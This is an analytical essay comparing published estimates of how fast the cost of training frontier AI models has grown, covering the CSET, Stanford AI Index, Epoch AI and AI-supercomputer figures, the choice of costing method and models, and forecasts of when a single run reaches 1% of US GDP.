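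Most of the gap between the two results comes from the compute trend. In orders of magnitude, CSET's constant-price case grows by 1.06 per year and Epoch AI's costs by 0.38, a difference of 0.68. Epoch AI later estimated that the compute of frontier models has grown 4.2 times per year since 2018, or 0.62 orders of magnitude. Using that rate instead of OpenAI's removes 0.44, or about two thirds, of the difference. If price-performance also improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, cost growth falls to 0.48, or 3.0 times per year. The remaining 0.10 comes from differences in the models, dates and methods of estimating costs. This breakdown is rough because the trends cover different periods, but it shows that CSET's choice of cloud prices had little to do with the high growth rate.

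### Was CSET right that the trend would break?

Lohn and Musser extended the trend to show that it had to end, not to forecast tenfold annual cost growth. In their projection, a single training run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) by October 2022 and as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023. They did not expect anyone to pay these costs, and concluded that the trend should break "within two to three years at the latest", if it hadn't done so already.

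CSET made a similar argument about the supply of chips. By December 2025, one model on the trendline would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If its supply estimate was ten times too low, that point would come only a year later.

The trend did break. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a follow-up for CSET, looked at models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line that bends towards slower growth fitted them much better than a straight line. By one statistical criterion, which penalises the bent line for its extra parameters, the straight line has a one in fifty million chance of being better. Epoch AI found a similar slowdown with its own definition of frontier models and dated it to around 2018.

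So the break probably came about four years before the CSET report, when the largest runs cost only millions of dollars. Limits on national budgets or the world's chip supply can't explain a slowdown that early. Epoch AI suggests that developers at first used small clusters and could expand quickly, until runs above roughly 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. It says it isn't confident in this explanation.

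Lohn and Musser also predicted that growth in compute would probably slow rather than end abruptly, and this has held up well. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, a growth rate of 4.5 times per year. But they were too pessimistic about the engineering. They wrote that coordinating many chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that developers could spread training for models like GPT-3 across many more chips.

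Lohn's follow-up doesn't give a growth rate for cost, but its figures of about $3 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4 imply growth of roughly 3.5 times per year. Using the earlier report's $4.6 million for GPT-3 gives roughly 3.0 times per year. Two models are too few for a reliable estimate, but both results are much closer to Epoch AI's 2.4 than to 11.5.

Lohn also wrote in 2023 that companies seemed more reluctant to increase their spending. Later costs don't support this, since the growth rate fitted to Epoch AI's cost data rises when newer models are included. Even so, Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million, a level CSET's line had reached by the end of 2021. For July 2025, the line gives about $2.5 trillion, roughly 5,000 times Grok 4's estimated cost.

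The argument that costs can't outgrow the economy forever also applies to slower trends, but they take much longer to reach that limit. If we start from GPT-3 at $1.65 million and let compute grow 4.2 times per year at constant prices, the cost of a training run passes US GDP in early 2032 instead of June 2026. If compute per dollar also doubles every two years, the cost passes US GDP in late 2035.

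## What growth do the Stanford AI Index figures show?

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the AI Index every year. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) lists estimates of what it would have cost to train well-known models on rented cloud hardware. Epoch AI made the estimates, in work led by Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman, who are also listed first on the study that gives the figure of 2.4. The report's section on training costs gives no growth rate. Comparing the first and last costs in its chart gives growth of about 6.6 times per year, while a line fitted to the rental costs of frontier models gives 2.5 times per year.

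### Chip-hours multiplied by a rental price

A cloud-rental cost needs only chip-hours and an hourly price. Epoch AI took the chip-hours from papers, press releases and technical reports. For the prices, it went through archived copies of the price lists of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A cloud provider charges different prices for different chips, and lower prices to customers who commit to renting for longer. Cottier and colleagues describe how they chose one price for each model:

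1. They took the prices of the chip the developer had used, at the provider it had most likely rented from. For Google's labs this was Google Cloud, and for OpenAI it was Microsoft Azure.
2. They estimated when the developer had obtained the hardware, by counting back from publication by the length of the training run and a further two months for preparation.
3. They picked the price closest to that date for a customer who commits to three years.

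Training runs are far shorter than three years, but Cottier and colleagues concluded that the listed three-year price is, on average, the closest to what a developer would really pay, even for a shorter rental. They had asked several cloud providers for quotes and found that large customers can negotiate prices well below the listed ones.

The exact price was often unavailable, so Epoch AI used the same provider's price from another date or, if there was none, another provider's price for the same chip. If a provider listed no three-year price, Epoch AI estimated one from that provider's other prices and usual discount. Using a price from another date made little difference, because listed prices for a given chip barely changed over time.

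For BLOOM, the method gives $1.99 million (about $1.71 per chip-hour), 1.7 times the likely true cost of $1.2 million. For OPT-175B, it gives $1.5 million, about a quarter less than the run actually cost. The amortized method underestimated the cost of both models.

### The figures in three editions

For the 2024 edition, Epoch AI started with models released since September 2015 that used more training compute than the median model of the two years around their release. Of these 138 models, 48 had enough published information for a cost estimate. The median rule is much looser than the top-10 rule, since about half of all models pass it.

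Stanford HAI gives exact costs for ten of the models. The table's last column lists the 2025 AI Index figures, as quoted in Visual Capitalist's *Charted* and, for the Transformer, in Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*.

| Model | Developer | Released | 2024 edition | 2025 edition, where quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | June 2017 | $930 | $670 |
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | $3,288 | – |
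| RoBERTa Large | Meta | July 2019 | $160,018 | – |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | $4.3 million | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | October 2021 | $6.4 million | – |
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | $1.3 million | – |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | $12.4 million | – |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | $78.4 million | $79 million |
| PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | – | $29 million |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | $3.9 million | $3 million |
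| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | $191.4 million | $192 million |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | February 2024 | – | $41 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | – | $170 million |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | – | $107 million |

The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra rose by about 1% or less between the two editions, while those for the Transformer and Llama 2 fell by roughly a quarter. The 2025 edition also added models from 2024, none of which cost as much as Gemini Ultra, so comparing only the most expensive model from each year would suggest that costs had stopped growing.

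Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280 fold but harmful incidents rise 56 percent* reports, based on the 2025 figures, that OpenAI, Meta and Google spent on average 28 times as much on their newest flagship model as on the one before. This multiple appears to be an average of increases in the table. Meta's cost rose 57-fold from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, OpenAI's 18-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Google's 6.6-fold from PaLM 2 to Gemini Ultra, which averages 27. But about a year passed between Meta's two models, almost three years between OpenAI's and only seven months between Google's. The annual growth factors are therefore about 54, 2.8 and 27, so the multiple of 28 is a poor measure of annual growth.

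The research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has no section on training costs, unlike the 2024 edition's. It does report that the combined capacity of the AI chips supplied by Nvidia, Google and other major chip designers has grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since 2022, but its overview incorrectly describes this as growth in the computing power behind notable models. All training runs, experiments and users share this chip capacity, so its growth can differ a lot from growth in the cost of a single training run.

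The chapter also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the training time of several of their largest models. This makes it harder to estimate chip-hours, and therefore rental costs.

### Why the ends of the chart give 6.6 times per year

Gemini Ultra cost about 206,000 times as much to train as the Transformer and came out 6.48 years later, so the annual growth factor is 206,000^(1 ÷ 6.48), or 6.6. The chart labels only the calendar years, and a reader who counts 2017 to 2023 as six years gets 7.7. The 2025 edition lowers the Transformer's cost from $930 to $670, which raises the growth factor from 6.6 to 7.0.

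The main problem is that the Transformer was a small model even for 2017. It is famous for its design, which nearly all large language models now use. According to Stanford HAI, training it took 7,400 petaFLOP, or 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, released four months later, used about 20,000 times as much. Cottier and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero's amortized cost at $600,000, the highest of any model at the time. Even GNMT had cost about $200,000 the year before.

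So the factor of 6.6 combines the rise in the cost of the largest training runs with the cost gap between a small research model and the largest runs of its day. If we start with AlphaGo Zero instead and use amortized costs at both ends, growth to Gemini Ultra's $30 million is only 1.9 times per year.

The compute figures have the same problem. Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so compute grew by a factor of about 11.3 per year between the two ends of the chart. This is close to OpenAI's rate of 11.5, which was too high for a similar reason.

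Other pairs of models from the 2024 edition give very different rates:

| First model | Last model | Cost multiplied by | Years between | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Gemini Ultra | 58,000 | 5.15 | 8.4x |
| Transformer | Gemini Ultra | 206,000 | 6.48 | 6.6x |
| Transformer | Llama 2 70B | 4,200 | 6.10 | 3.9x |
| GPT-3 | Gemini Ultra | 44 | 3.52 | 2.9x |

A log-linear regression on all ten costs gives growth of 5.5 times per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.4 to 8.8, which excludes Epoch AI's figure of 2.4. Leaving out the two cheapest models, the Transformer and BERT-Large, lowers the result to 3.1. The seven models from GPT-3 onwards give 2.4, but this match with Epoch AI's figure is partly luck, because seven models over three and a half years are compatible with anything from slightly falling costs to growth of almost 7 times per year.

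### The regression on rental costs

Cottier and colleagues estimated a growth rate for frontier models by applying the top-10 rule and fitting a line to the rental costs of the remaining models. Some of these costs had already appeared in the 2024 AI Index. The table compares the resulting growth rate in both versions of their paper with the amortized fit.

| | Rental costs, first version | Rental costs, revision | Amortized costs, revision |
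|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 40 | 36 | 41 |
| Growth factor per year | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Published interval | 2.1 to 3.2 (95%) | 2.1 to 3.1 (90%) | 2.0 to 2.9 (90%) |
| Slope (OOM per year) | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| R-squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The rental costs lie somewhat closer to their trend line than the amortized costs do to theirs. One likely reason is that the rental method needs fewer guesses, since it doesn't use the age of the chips or an estimated purchase price for TPUs. The two samples differ slightly, so the R-squared comparison is only rough.

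The difference between 2.5 and 6.6 comes almost entirely from the choice of models. Both numbers are based on rental prices, and Gemini Ultra is the most expensive model in the AI Index data. But the regression leaves out small models like the Transformer, and no single model at either end determines its slope.

### Why twice the cost gives nearly the same growth

Rental costs are about twice as high as amortized costs on average. Rental prices also cover the provider's buildings, staff, idle hours and profit, which amortized costs exclude. Most frontier developers own their hardware or have private rental agreements, so Cottier and colleagues expect rental prices to overstate what these developers pay. They recommend the amortized method for the costs of individual models, but consider rental prices valid for growth rates.

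Both methods use the same chip-hours and differ only in the price per hour. If the ratio between the two prices stayed constant, both methods would give the same slope. The ratio would have to grow more than sixfold over eight years to raise the slope by 0.1 OOM per year. The two fitted slopes differ by only 0.02 OOM per year, which corresponds to the ratio growing by a factor of about 1.4 over the same period.

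The ratio varies much more between models than the average suggests. It is about 2 for GPT-3, OPT-175B and GPT-4, which their developers trained on GPUs, but more than 6 for LaMDA and Gemini Ultra, which Google trained on TPUs. The amortized method uses an estimate of what a TPU costs Google, while the rental price is what Google charges its customers.

The gap between the two estimates also depends on the age of the chips. Under the amortized method, Gemini Ultra's chips had lost more than half their value between their announcement and the start of training, but listed rental prices hardly fall as a chip gets older. This makes the rental estimate for a run on old chips especially high relative to the amortized one. Such differences mostly add scatter to the two fits. They would change the growth rate only if models with a high ratio of rental to amortized cost were concentrated at the beginning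 or end of the period. Gemini Ultra is at the end, which may help to explain why the rental slope is slightly steeper.

Cottier and colleagues also tested whether the two growth rates differ and got a p-value of 0.13. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear 13% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

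The test accounts for the fact that the two fits share most of their models and chip-hours. An error in a model's chip-hours raises or lowers both of its costs, so it has little effect on the difference between the slopes. This makes the test much more sensitive than a comparison of the two confidence intervals. Treating the fits as independent would give a p-value of about 0.8. Even so, the test can't prove that the rates are the same, and rental costs could be growing a few percent faster per year than amortized costs.

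## Does another way of costing the hardware change the rate?

Pricing frontier training runs at cloud-rental rates instead of amortized cost raises the growth rate only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.5 times per year. Counting the full purchase price of the cluster also gives 2.5, and using other depreciation rates makes no significant difference. Leaving out the models trained on Google's TPUs changes the rate more than any other variation in the 2024 study, raising it to 3.0.

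### The full price of the cluster

Cottier and colleagues calculated the acquisition cost by multiplying the number of chips by the price per chip, including its share of the server and network costs. This method doesn't depend on the length of the training run, so it requires less guesswork. For GPU clusters, they estimate that the result is within a factor of two of the true cost (at 90% confidence), compared with a factor of three or four for the amortized cost. A trend line fitted to 40 such estimates grows by a factor of 2.5 per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.0.

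This is faster than one would expect from the amortized costs. The amortized hardware cost is the acquisition cost multiplied by the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, and a longer run uses up more. If runs get longer every year, the cost of a run should grow faster than the cost of the cluster. Cottier and colleagues assume that runs get longer by a factor of 1.2 per year:

expected growth in acquisition cost = 2.4 ÷ 1.2 = 2.0 times per year

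The first version of the paper called the two growth rates similar. The revision adds this calculation and attributes the gap between 2.0 and 2.5 to the two fits using different sets of models.

That may be right, but the expected value of 2.0 is weakly supported. The factor of 1.2 comes from Epoch AI's data on all notable models since 2010, starting with a vision system that MIT researchers trained for one day. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 per year (90% CI 1.3 to 1.5), which would lower the expected rate to 1.7. If frontier runs had not become longer between 2016 and 2023, the expected rate would be 2.4, leaving almost no difference to explain.

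A run on older chips also uses up less value, but this effect is too small to hide that of longer runs. To account for the difference between 2.0 and 2.5, the chips used at the end of the seven-year period would have to be almost five years older when training began than those used at the start. Gemini Ultra, one of the last models in the sample, trained on chips that were about two years old.

### Why do supercomputer costs grow more slowly?

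*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of the machines themselves, gives a lower rate. The hardware cost of leading AI clusters grew by 1.9 times per year (90% CI 1.8 to 2.1). This estimate comes from a line fitted to 57 of the roughly 500 large clusters in the dataset, those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between January 2019 and the start of March 2025.

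The costing method is close to that of the 2024 study. Pilz and colleagues used the owner's published cost where there was one. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the latest known price and by the same overheads for servers and networking. They then took off 15% because large buyers negotiate discounts. A fixed discount does not affect the growth rate.

Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why their growth rate of 1.9 times per year is lower than the 2.4 for training costs. One is that training runs have become longer, by 1.4 times per year among the ten largest, which would make the cost of a run grow faster than the cost of the machine. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.4 gives 2.7, which is more than 2.4, but using the slower rate of 1.2 gives 2.3. Longer runs could therefore explain the difference.

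The length of the training runs can't explain the difference between the supercomputer study's 1.9 and the acquisition-cost fit's 2.5. Both measure the price of clusters, which doesn't depend on how long the runs last.

The other reason they give is that research staff are a large and growing part of development costs. This can't explain any of the gap, because the 2.4 figure covers only hardware and energy. They cite Cottier and colleagues for the claim that the staff share is growing, but that study found that the share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

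Part of the remaining difference comes from who owns the machines. In 2019 the fastest AI supercomputers belonged mainly to governments, which built them for scientific research. The fastest, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cost about $200 million, so the trend line starts at a high cost. xAI's Colossus, the fastest in March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion.

| What the line follows | Period | Growth per year | 90% CI |
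|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that trained frontier models (Cottier and colleagues) | Late 2015 to 2023 | 2.5x | 2.1 to 3.0 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, all owners (Pilz and colleagues) | 2019 to early 2025 | 1.9x | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, companies only (Pilz and colleagues) | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.1x | 1.9 to 2.3 |

If the samples were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 2.5 and 1.9 about 3% of the time. For companies' machines, the figure is about 10%.

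A training run also doesn't need all of the largest machine. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the biggest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. The required speed grew by a factor of 3.4 per year, and the speed of the machines by a factor of 3.0. This difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.18), but if it is real, training runs have been using a growing share of the largest machines. The cost of the share in use would then grow by a factor of about 2.3 per year, which is within the interval of the acquisition-cost fit.

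The supercomputer data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and include a matching machine for about half of the 25 largest training runs. Companies also have more reason than governments to keep their systems secret. The study is good evidence about the largest machines that owners have disclosed, but only indirect evidence about the cost of training.

### Without TPUs, costs grow by 3.0 times per year

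When Cottier and colleagues removed the models trained on TPUs, 22 of the 41 remained.

| | All models | Without TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 41 | 22 |
| Growth factor per year | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 90% CI | 2.0 to 2.9 | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Slope (OOM per year) | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| R-squared | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The revised paper's text gives the rate without TPUs as 2.9, the figure in the first version's table. The slope is 0.47 in both versions, or a factor of about 2.95, so the difference is only due to rounding.

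The difference between 2.4 and 3.0 is much larger. Over seven years, costs rise about 460-fold at the lower rate and 2,200-fold at the higher one. The two confidence intervals overlap, but the difference is significant (p < 0.01) in a test that accounts for the 22 models the fits share.

The study assigns a price of about $5,000 to every generation of TPU from 2015 to 2021. Nvidia's prices rose over roughly the same period, from $5,699 for the P100 in 2016 to $15,000 for the A100 in 2020. If TPUs also became more expensive, using a flat price would understate the cost of the later TPU-trained models and make the estimated growth rate too low.

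### Where the $5,000 comes from

Cottier and colleagues did not assume that the price was flat. They started from a chip with a known cost and adjusted it for speed and date:

TPU cost = cost of the known chip × (TPU speed ÷ speed of the known chip) × date factor

The date factor accounts for price-performance improving by 0.14 orders of magnitude per year. The same performance cost more in earlier years, so the factor is larger for older TPUs. For the low estimate, the known chip is Nvidia's H100, which cost an estimated $8,665 to manufacture, including its share of the server. The TPU v4 is 28% as fast and has a date factor of 1.48, so its estimated cost is about $3,600, or about $2,200 without the server.

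The high estimate applies the same reasoning to Nvidia's sale prices for comparable chips. The final figure is the geometric mean of the two estimates.

| Generation | Year | Speed relative to the H100 | Date factor | Low estimate | High estimate | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 2015 | 5% | 10.66 | $2,650 | $11,263 | $5,463 |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 9% | 5.38 | $2,619 | $9,752 | $5,054 |
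| TPU v3 | 2018 | 12% | 3.90 | $2,591 | $10,742 | $5,276 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 28% | 1.48 | $2,203 | $12,119 | $5,176 |

From the first TPU generation to the fourth, speed rose by a factor of 5.6 while the date factor fell by a factor of 7.2. These changes nearly cancel, so the estimated TPU price stays flat. This is compatible with rising GPU prices, because the speed of Nvidia's chips increased much faster. The A100 does 16 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the P100.

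### Does the flat price flatten the trend?

Another way of costing the hardware probably changes the rate only a little. The slope is 0.38 for all models and 0.47 without the TPU-trained ones. If the TPU-trained models have roughly the same average date, spread of dates and average cost as the others, their own slope is about 0.28, or growth of 1.9 times per year. To raise that to 3.0 times per year, the rate for the other models, by changing the chip price alone, the TPU v4 would have to cost about 15 times as much as the TPU v1, or roughly $80,000. The A100, a faster chip whose price included Nvidia's profit, sold for $15,000.

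Using the high estimate for every TPU wouldn't change the growth rate much either. It is about twice the geometric mean in each generation (1.9 to 2.3 times), so it raises early and late costs by nearly the same proportion. Doubling the price of all TPUs would change the overall growth rate only if the share of models trained on TPUs had changed over time. If that share had risen from 30% to 65% of the sample over seven years, the doubling would raise the growth rate from 2.4 to about 2.5 times per year.

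Most of the difference must therefore come from the models and how their developers trained them. Gemini Ultra, for example, used 2.5 times as much compute as GPT-4 but cost $30 million, compared with GPT-4's $40 million. Cottier and colleagues attribute this partly to Google avoiding Nvidia's markup and partly to the age of the chips. Because Gemini Ultra came out in the last month of the period, its low cost reduces the slope, but only slightly, since it is one of 41 models. At GPT-4's cost per operation, it would have cost $100 million, which would raise the overall slope by only about 0.01.

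The 3.0 rate is the better guide to costs for developers who buy GPUs, because it is based on chips with market prices and its points lie closer to the line. But Google is one of the largest developers of frontier models, and if its chips do cost it less, leaving them out overstates growth across the whole frontier. The 2.4 rate includes Google but relies on much rougher data. Cottier and colleagues consider their TPU chip costs accurate only within a factor of four, compared with a factor of two for GPUs.

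### Depreciation and purchase dates hardly matter

Cottier and colleagues replaced the standard depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year with 0.10 and 0.18, the ends of its range. They also tried an extreme rate of 0.30, based on Nvidia's claim that a single GPU had become a thousand times faster at running finished models in ten years. None of the three changed the growth rate significantly.

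| Depreciation rate (OOM per year) | Value lost per year | Average change in cost, as published | Change in hardware cost for chips 18 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 21% | −15% | −18% |
| 0.14 | 28% | – | – |
| 0.18 | 34% | +10% | +12% |
| 0.30 | 50% | +30% | +23% |

The last column shows the result of the amortization formula for a single case. More than doubling the depreciation rate raises the cost by only a quarter. The run uses up a larger share of the chips' value, but this is partly offset because the chips are worth less when the run starts.

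In the formula, a different depreciation rate changes the cost of every run by the same factor if the chips are equally old when training starts, so the slope stays the same. The slope changes only if that age trends up or down over the years. For example, if developers in 2023 used chips half a year older than developers in 2016 did, raising the depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.30 would lower the growth factor from 2.40 to 2.34.

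A depreciation rate that changed over time would have a similarly small effect. If it had risen steadily from 0.14 to 0.17 (Epoch AI's figure for recent chips) over seven years, the growth factor would be about 2.43.

Changing the assumed dates also leaves the growth rate the same. When Cottier and colleagues assumed that buyers waited 180 days for their GPUs instead of 90, and that training began 60 days earlier than in the main estimate, their cost estimates rose by only 10% on average.

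### Adding experiments

All these rates exclude the cost of the experiments before the final run and of the people who did them. Cottier and colleagues estimated both costs, but only for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

For the experiments, they multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence behind this range varies a lot:

- The smaller versions of GPT-3 add at least 14% to the compute of the final run, without counting failures and other experiments.
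- BLOOM's developers spent about 63% of their compute on smaller models, which implies a factor of 2.7.
- The team behind OPT-175B put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- An estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure implies a factor of 1.5, but it counts some tuning and retraining as part of training.

With experiments included, the amortized hardware cost rises from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. The models came out 2.8 years apart, so the cost grew by 3.0 times per year. (Cottier and colleagues describe the gap as three and a half years, which would give 2.4.) The cost of the final runs alone grew by 2.9 times per year between the same two models. The two rates are nearly equal because the study draws the factor that accounts for experiments from the same range for both models, so the comparison can't show whether experiments became a larger or smaller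 part of the total.

We can still work out how much a change in the factor would matter. If it had risen from 1.2 to 4 over seven years, growth would be 2.9 times per year for all the compute in development, compared with 2.4 for final runs alone. If it had fallen from 4 to 1.2, growth for all the compute would be 2.0. These are extreme cases, since they treat the whole range of uncertainty as a trend.

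*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the experiments behind a new training method or model design grew by 2.5 times per year (95% CI 1.9 to 3.4), excluding experiments that needed negligible compute. The paper puts the growth in computing performance per dollar at about 1.3 times per year, so the cost of such an experiment would grow by about 1.9 times per year. That is slower than the 2.4 times per year for final runs, although the uncertainty is wide enough to include 2.4. Total spending on experiments also depends on how many a developer runs, which the growth in compute per innovation doesn't measure.

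### Adding staff

Even a large change in staff's share of development costs would have a modest effect on growth. The share ranged from 29% to 49% among the four models. If it had risen from 29% to 49% over seven years, total costs would have grown by a factor of 2.5 per year instead of 2.4, and if it had fallen from 49% to 29%, they would have grown by a factor of 2.3.

The 49% staff share is for Gemini Ultra, and Cottier and colleagues consider it unusually high. Google listed 941 contributors, many of whom probably did little work on the model, and the low estimate for TPU costs makes the hardware share look small. If the hardware and energy cost twice as much, the staff share would fall to about a third.

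The number of listed contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4, or by 2.4 times per year. Hardware costs grew somewhat faster between the two models, but the rates were close enough to keep staff's share of the total roughly stable. The calculation uses the same pay for every model, with a median of $330,000 per year. If OpenAI's pay rose between 2020 and 2023, staff costs grew faster than the study estimates.

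## How much depends on which models count as frontier?

Leaving out the TPU-trained models raised the growth rate mainly because it changed which models were counted. Epoch AI's 2023 study contains a larger shift of the same kind. It estimated that costs grew by 3.1 times per year across all notable systems but by only 1.6 times per year among the largest ones, using the same formula and price data for both.

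### From compute to dollars

The study divides training compute by the number of operations that a dollar of hardware performs in two years at 35% of its top speed:

cost = training compute ÷ (price-performance × 35% × two years)

Epoch AI chose 35% because it is midway between the 30% usually recommended for language models and the 40% for other systems. The formula covers only the chips. For GPT-3, electricity would have added roughly $170,000, or about a fifth of the hardware cost.

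The study estimates hardware price-performance in two ways. Method 1 uses a trend line fitted to 470 GPUs, in which price-performance doubles about every two and a half years, and takes the value at the system's release date. This doesn't require knowing which chips the developer used, so it covers all 124 systems. Method 2 uses the speed and price of the actual chip. Publications for 78 of the systems gave specific hardware information, and Method 2 covers the 48 of those that used Nvidia GPUs.

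The two methods compare as follows for GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The Method 1 speed is calculated backward from the published cost.

| Step | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Average GPU in May 2020 | Nvidia V100 at $9,030 |
| Speed per dollar | 20 billion FLOP per second | 12.4 billion FLOP per second |
| FLOP per dollar, after two years at 35% | 4.4 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^17 |
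| Cost of GPT-3 | $700,000 | $1.1 million |

### All systems and large-scale systems

| Systems | Method | Number | Growth (OOM per year) | 90% CI | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2009 to 2022 | 1 | 124 | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.57 | 3.2x |
| All, 2009 to 2022 | 2 | 48 | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.52 | 2.8x |
| All, 2009 to 2022 | Weighted mixture | – | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.56 | 3.1x |
| Large-scale, 2015 to 2022 | 1 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 1.6x |
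| Large-scale, 2016 to 2022 | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 1.6x |

Epoch AI advises against using the fit to six systems, and the study's figures for it are inconsistent. The study lists the start and end of that line as $200 and $70,000, which would mean growth of 0.45 OOM per year, not 0.2.

The large-scale group began with the very large models that Sevilla and colleagues separated from the rest in 2022. The cost study added five newer ones (Chinchilla, PaLM, OPT-175B, Parti and Minerva) because they looked large on a plot. Sevilla and colleagues tried several cut-offs for their own group and found that its compute trend changed little, though they accepted that the exact cut-off was debatable.

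The large-scale trend also starts six years later than the trend for all systems. That explains only a small part of the gap, since the trend for all systems is still 0.44 OOM per year when measured from September 2015.

The growth rate for all systems, 3.1 times per year, describes a typical notable system rather than the frontier. The trend line rises from two cents in June 2009 to $80,000 in July 2022. Around then, Google released the most expensive system, Minerva, a language model for mathematics that cost an estimated $3.27 million, about 40 times as much. The line for large-scale systems ends at about $1 million, much closer to Minerva's cost.

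The two trends can't both continue for long. At their published rates, the lines would cross in about 2026, after which the average notable system would cost more than the average large-scale one. Epoch AI saw the problem but still extended both lines to 2030, projecting a cost of $500 million for the average system and $80 million for the large-scale system.

Rounding also makes the large-scale rate look lower than it was. The commonly cited growth of 1.6 times per year comes from a slope rounded to 0.2 orders of magnitude per year. The study's notes give the slope before rounding as 0.24 or 0.25, which is growth of 1.7 to 1.8 times per year.

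### One expensive Go program

Epoch AI attributes the slow growth among large-scale systems mainly to a few very expensive early ones. The most important is AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, which cost an estimated $1.5 million, about 5,000 times the cost on the trend line for all systems. No system cost more until Megatron-Turing NLG, at $2.1 million, four years later. PaLM cost $3.2 million in 2022, but that was only about 50 times the trend-line cost. From AlphaGo Zero to Minerva, the record cost grew by a factor of just 1.2 per year.

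Costly systems early in the period flatten a regression line by raising its left end. The Method 2 data contain no AlphaGo systems, because those ran on TPUs, but GNMT has the same effect there. GNMT cost an estimated $300,000 in September 2016, and no system in that dataset cost more until GPT-3, over three and a half years later.

Much therefore depends on AlphaGo Zero's actual cost. The $1.5 million estimate comes from Method 1, under which a dollar bought about 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP in 2017, so AlphaGo Zero would have taken about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. An overview of large-scale models by Epoch AI likewise puts AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master above 10^23 FLOP, more than ten times any earlier model.

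Epoch AI's later cost table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 500 times less than the earlier figure, and gives a cost of $600,000. With the smaller compute figure, Method 1 gives a cost of about $3,000. That would put AlphaGo Zero ten times above the all-systems line, which is not unusual for a large model.

The two compute figures may count different work. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and producing those games took far more hardware than updating the model. The smaller compute figure may cover only the updates, while the $600,000 also covers the chips used to play the games. This is a guess, but it would explain why the table implies only about 10^15 FLOP per dollar for AlphaGo Zero and 40 times as much for JFT, a Google vision model from three months earlier.

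A calculation from cloud prices put AlphaGo Zero's cost much higher, at $35 million, and *Wired* reported in 2017 that the hardware had cost up to that much. Epoch AI considered both figures and thought the true training cost was at least around $17 million. If so, AlphaGo Zero would have been the most expensive model to train until GPT-4, and the large-scale trend line should have been even flatter.

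The AlphaGo programs also affect fits that use the top-10 rule. For the 51 models in the cost table up to the end of 2023, leaving out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master raises the estimated growth in cost from 2.4 to 2.7 times per year.

### 2032 or 2047?

Epoch AI used the two rates to forecast when a single training run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. The threshold follows Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which took 1% of the richest country's GDP as a ceiling on spending. The forecast starts from Minerva in mid-2022. Its cost was 10^6.51 dollars and the threshold is 10^11.37, so:

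year = 2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) ÷ growth in OOM per year

| Growth rate used | OOM per year | Year reached | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 0.49 | 2032 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Large-scale, as published | 0.2 | 2047 | 2035 to 2071 |
| Large-scale, before rounding (recalculated) | 0.25 | 2042 | – |

The choice of systems moves the date by 15 years. Five of those years come from rounding 0.25 down to 0.2.

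The study's own best guess was 2040, with a range of 2033 to 2062. It assumes that the cost grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude per year from $380 million in 2025. The starting cost is far above the trend because other estimates for individual models were much higher than the study's. The growth rate is low because Epoch AI expected spending to slow as it became harder to afford. Epoch AI says it based the size of this adjustment on intuition.

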